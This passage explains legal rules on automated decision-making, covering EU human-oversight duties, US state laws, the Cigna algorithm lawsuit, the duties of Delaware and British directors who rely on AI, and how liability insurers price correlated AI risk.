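Green's criticism applies to part of Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a system but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since teaching Skitka's students about it prevented only some of their errors. A regulator could ask firms how many planted errors their reviewers caught, which would be better evidence that oversight works than a training certificate.

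### State rules in the United States

The US has no general federal law on automated decisions, but older laws apply to them. For example, lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Several states have added their own rules.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | Health insurers | A doctor or other qualified professional must decide whether care is medically necessary | January 2025 |
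| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Employers | Tell workers and applicants about AI in employment decisions, and avoid discriminatory use | January 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | Larger businesses that use automated systems for decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care | Give notice and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out | January 2027 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Firms that use automated systems in decisions such as hiring, lending and insurance | Explain bad outcomes and offer correction of data and human review | January 2027 |

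Colorado's law replaces a broader one from 2024 that never took effect. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so some of these rules may change, though an executive order can't repeal them by itself.

Under California's privacy regulations, a decision doesn't count as automated if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds would clearly not meet this standard. But the standard doesn't require reviewers to be accurate, so the people who judged used cars carefully but inaccurately would meet it.

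A firm's own promises can matter as much as these rules. In March 2025 a federal judge in California, Dale Drozd, let part of a lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. Patients could therefore argue that Cigna had broken its own rules, whether or not its refusals were medically correct.

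Patients still have to prove that an algorithm handled their claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* points out that insurers sometimes deny this, and that patients can seldom see the records that would show whether it happened. The patients suing Cigna may get further, because the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to a court filing, *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial date was 30 November 2027, more than five years after the refusals that ProPublica described.

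### Directors and their insurers

Directors who use AI remain responsible for their decisions, but they rarely pay for bad ones themselves. The company usually pays, as Krafton did when it broke its contract.

Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, protects directors who rely in good faith on company officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. The law refers to people, so it isn't clear that a chatbot counts. A director who acts directly on a chatbot's forecast is probably less protected than one who acts on a finance chief's report, even if the finance chief used the same chatbot. This gives boards a reason to have a named person check AI work before it reaches them. But it could also lead to review in name only, where the finance chief forwards the forecast without checking it.

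Many Delaware companies shield their directors from paying damages for carelessness, so shareholders who want money from a director generally have to show something worse, such as a conflict of interest or a decision to ignore clear warnings that an AI system was breaking the law. British law requires directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. A British director could therefore use AI to prepare for a vote but should not simply let it decide how to vote.

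Directors' and officers' insurance covers legal costs and settlements when someone sues the people who run a company. It does not cover ordinary business losses. If a board builds an unneeded factory because of a bad AI forecast, the insurer won't cover the loss, but it may pay to defend the directors if shareholders sue.

Folkard and Cornelius (2026), in *Who pays when AI gets it wrong in the boardroom?*, examine how insurers approach this risk. One underwrites cyber insurance and the other managers' liability cover, and an AI failure could involve both types of insurance. If a criminal tampers with a company's forecasting system and the board then makes a disastrous purchase, the cyber insurer might call the loss a bad business decision, while the liability insurer might call it a cyberattack. Some insurers have also tried to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. In 2025 the US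 insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion of almost any claim connected with AI for its directors' and other liability policies.

Insurers are at particular risk when many boards use the same model, because one flaw could lead to claims from all of them at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 boards, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim over an AI mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will seldom see more than 20. If all the boards rely on one model, with a 1% chance per year that a flaw in it misleads them all, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. It would therefore need to know which model each board uses, as well as who checks the model's advice.
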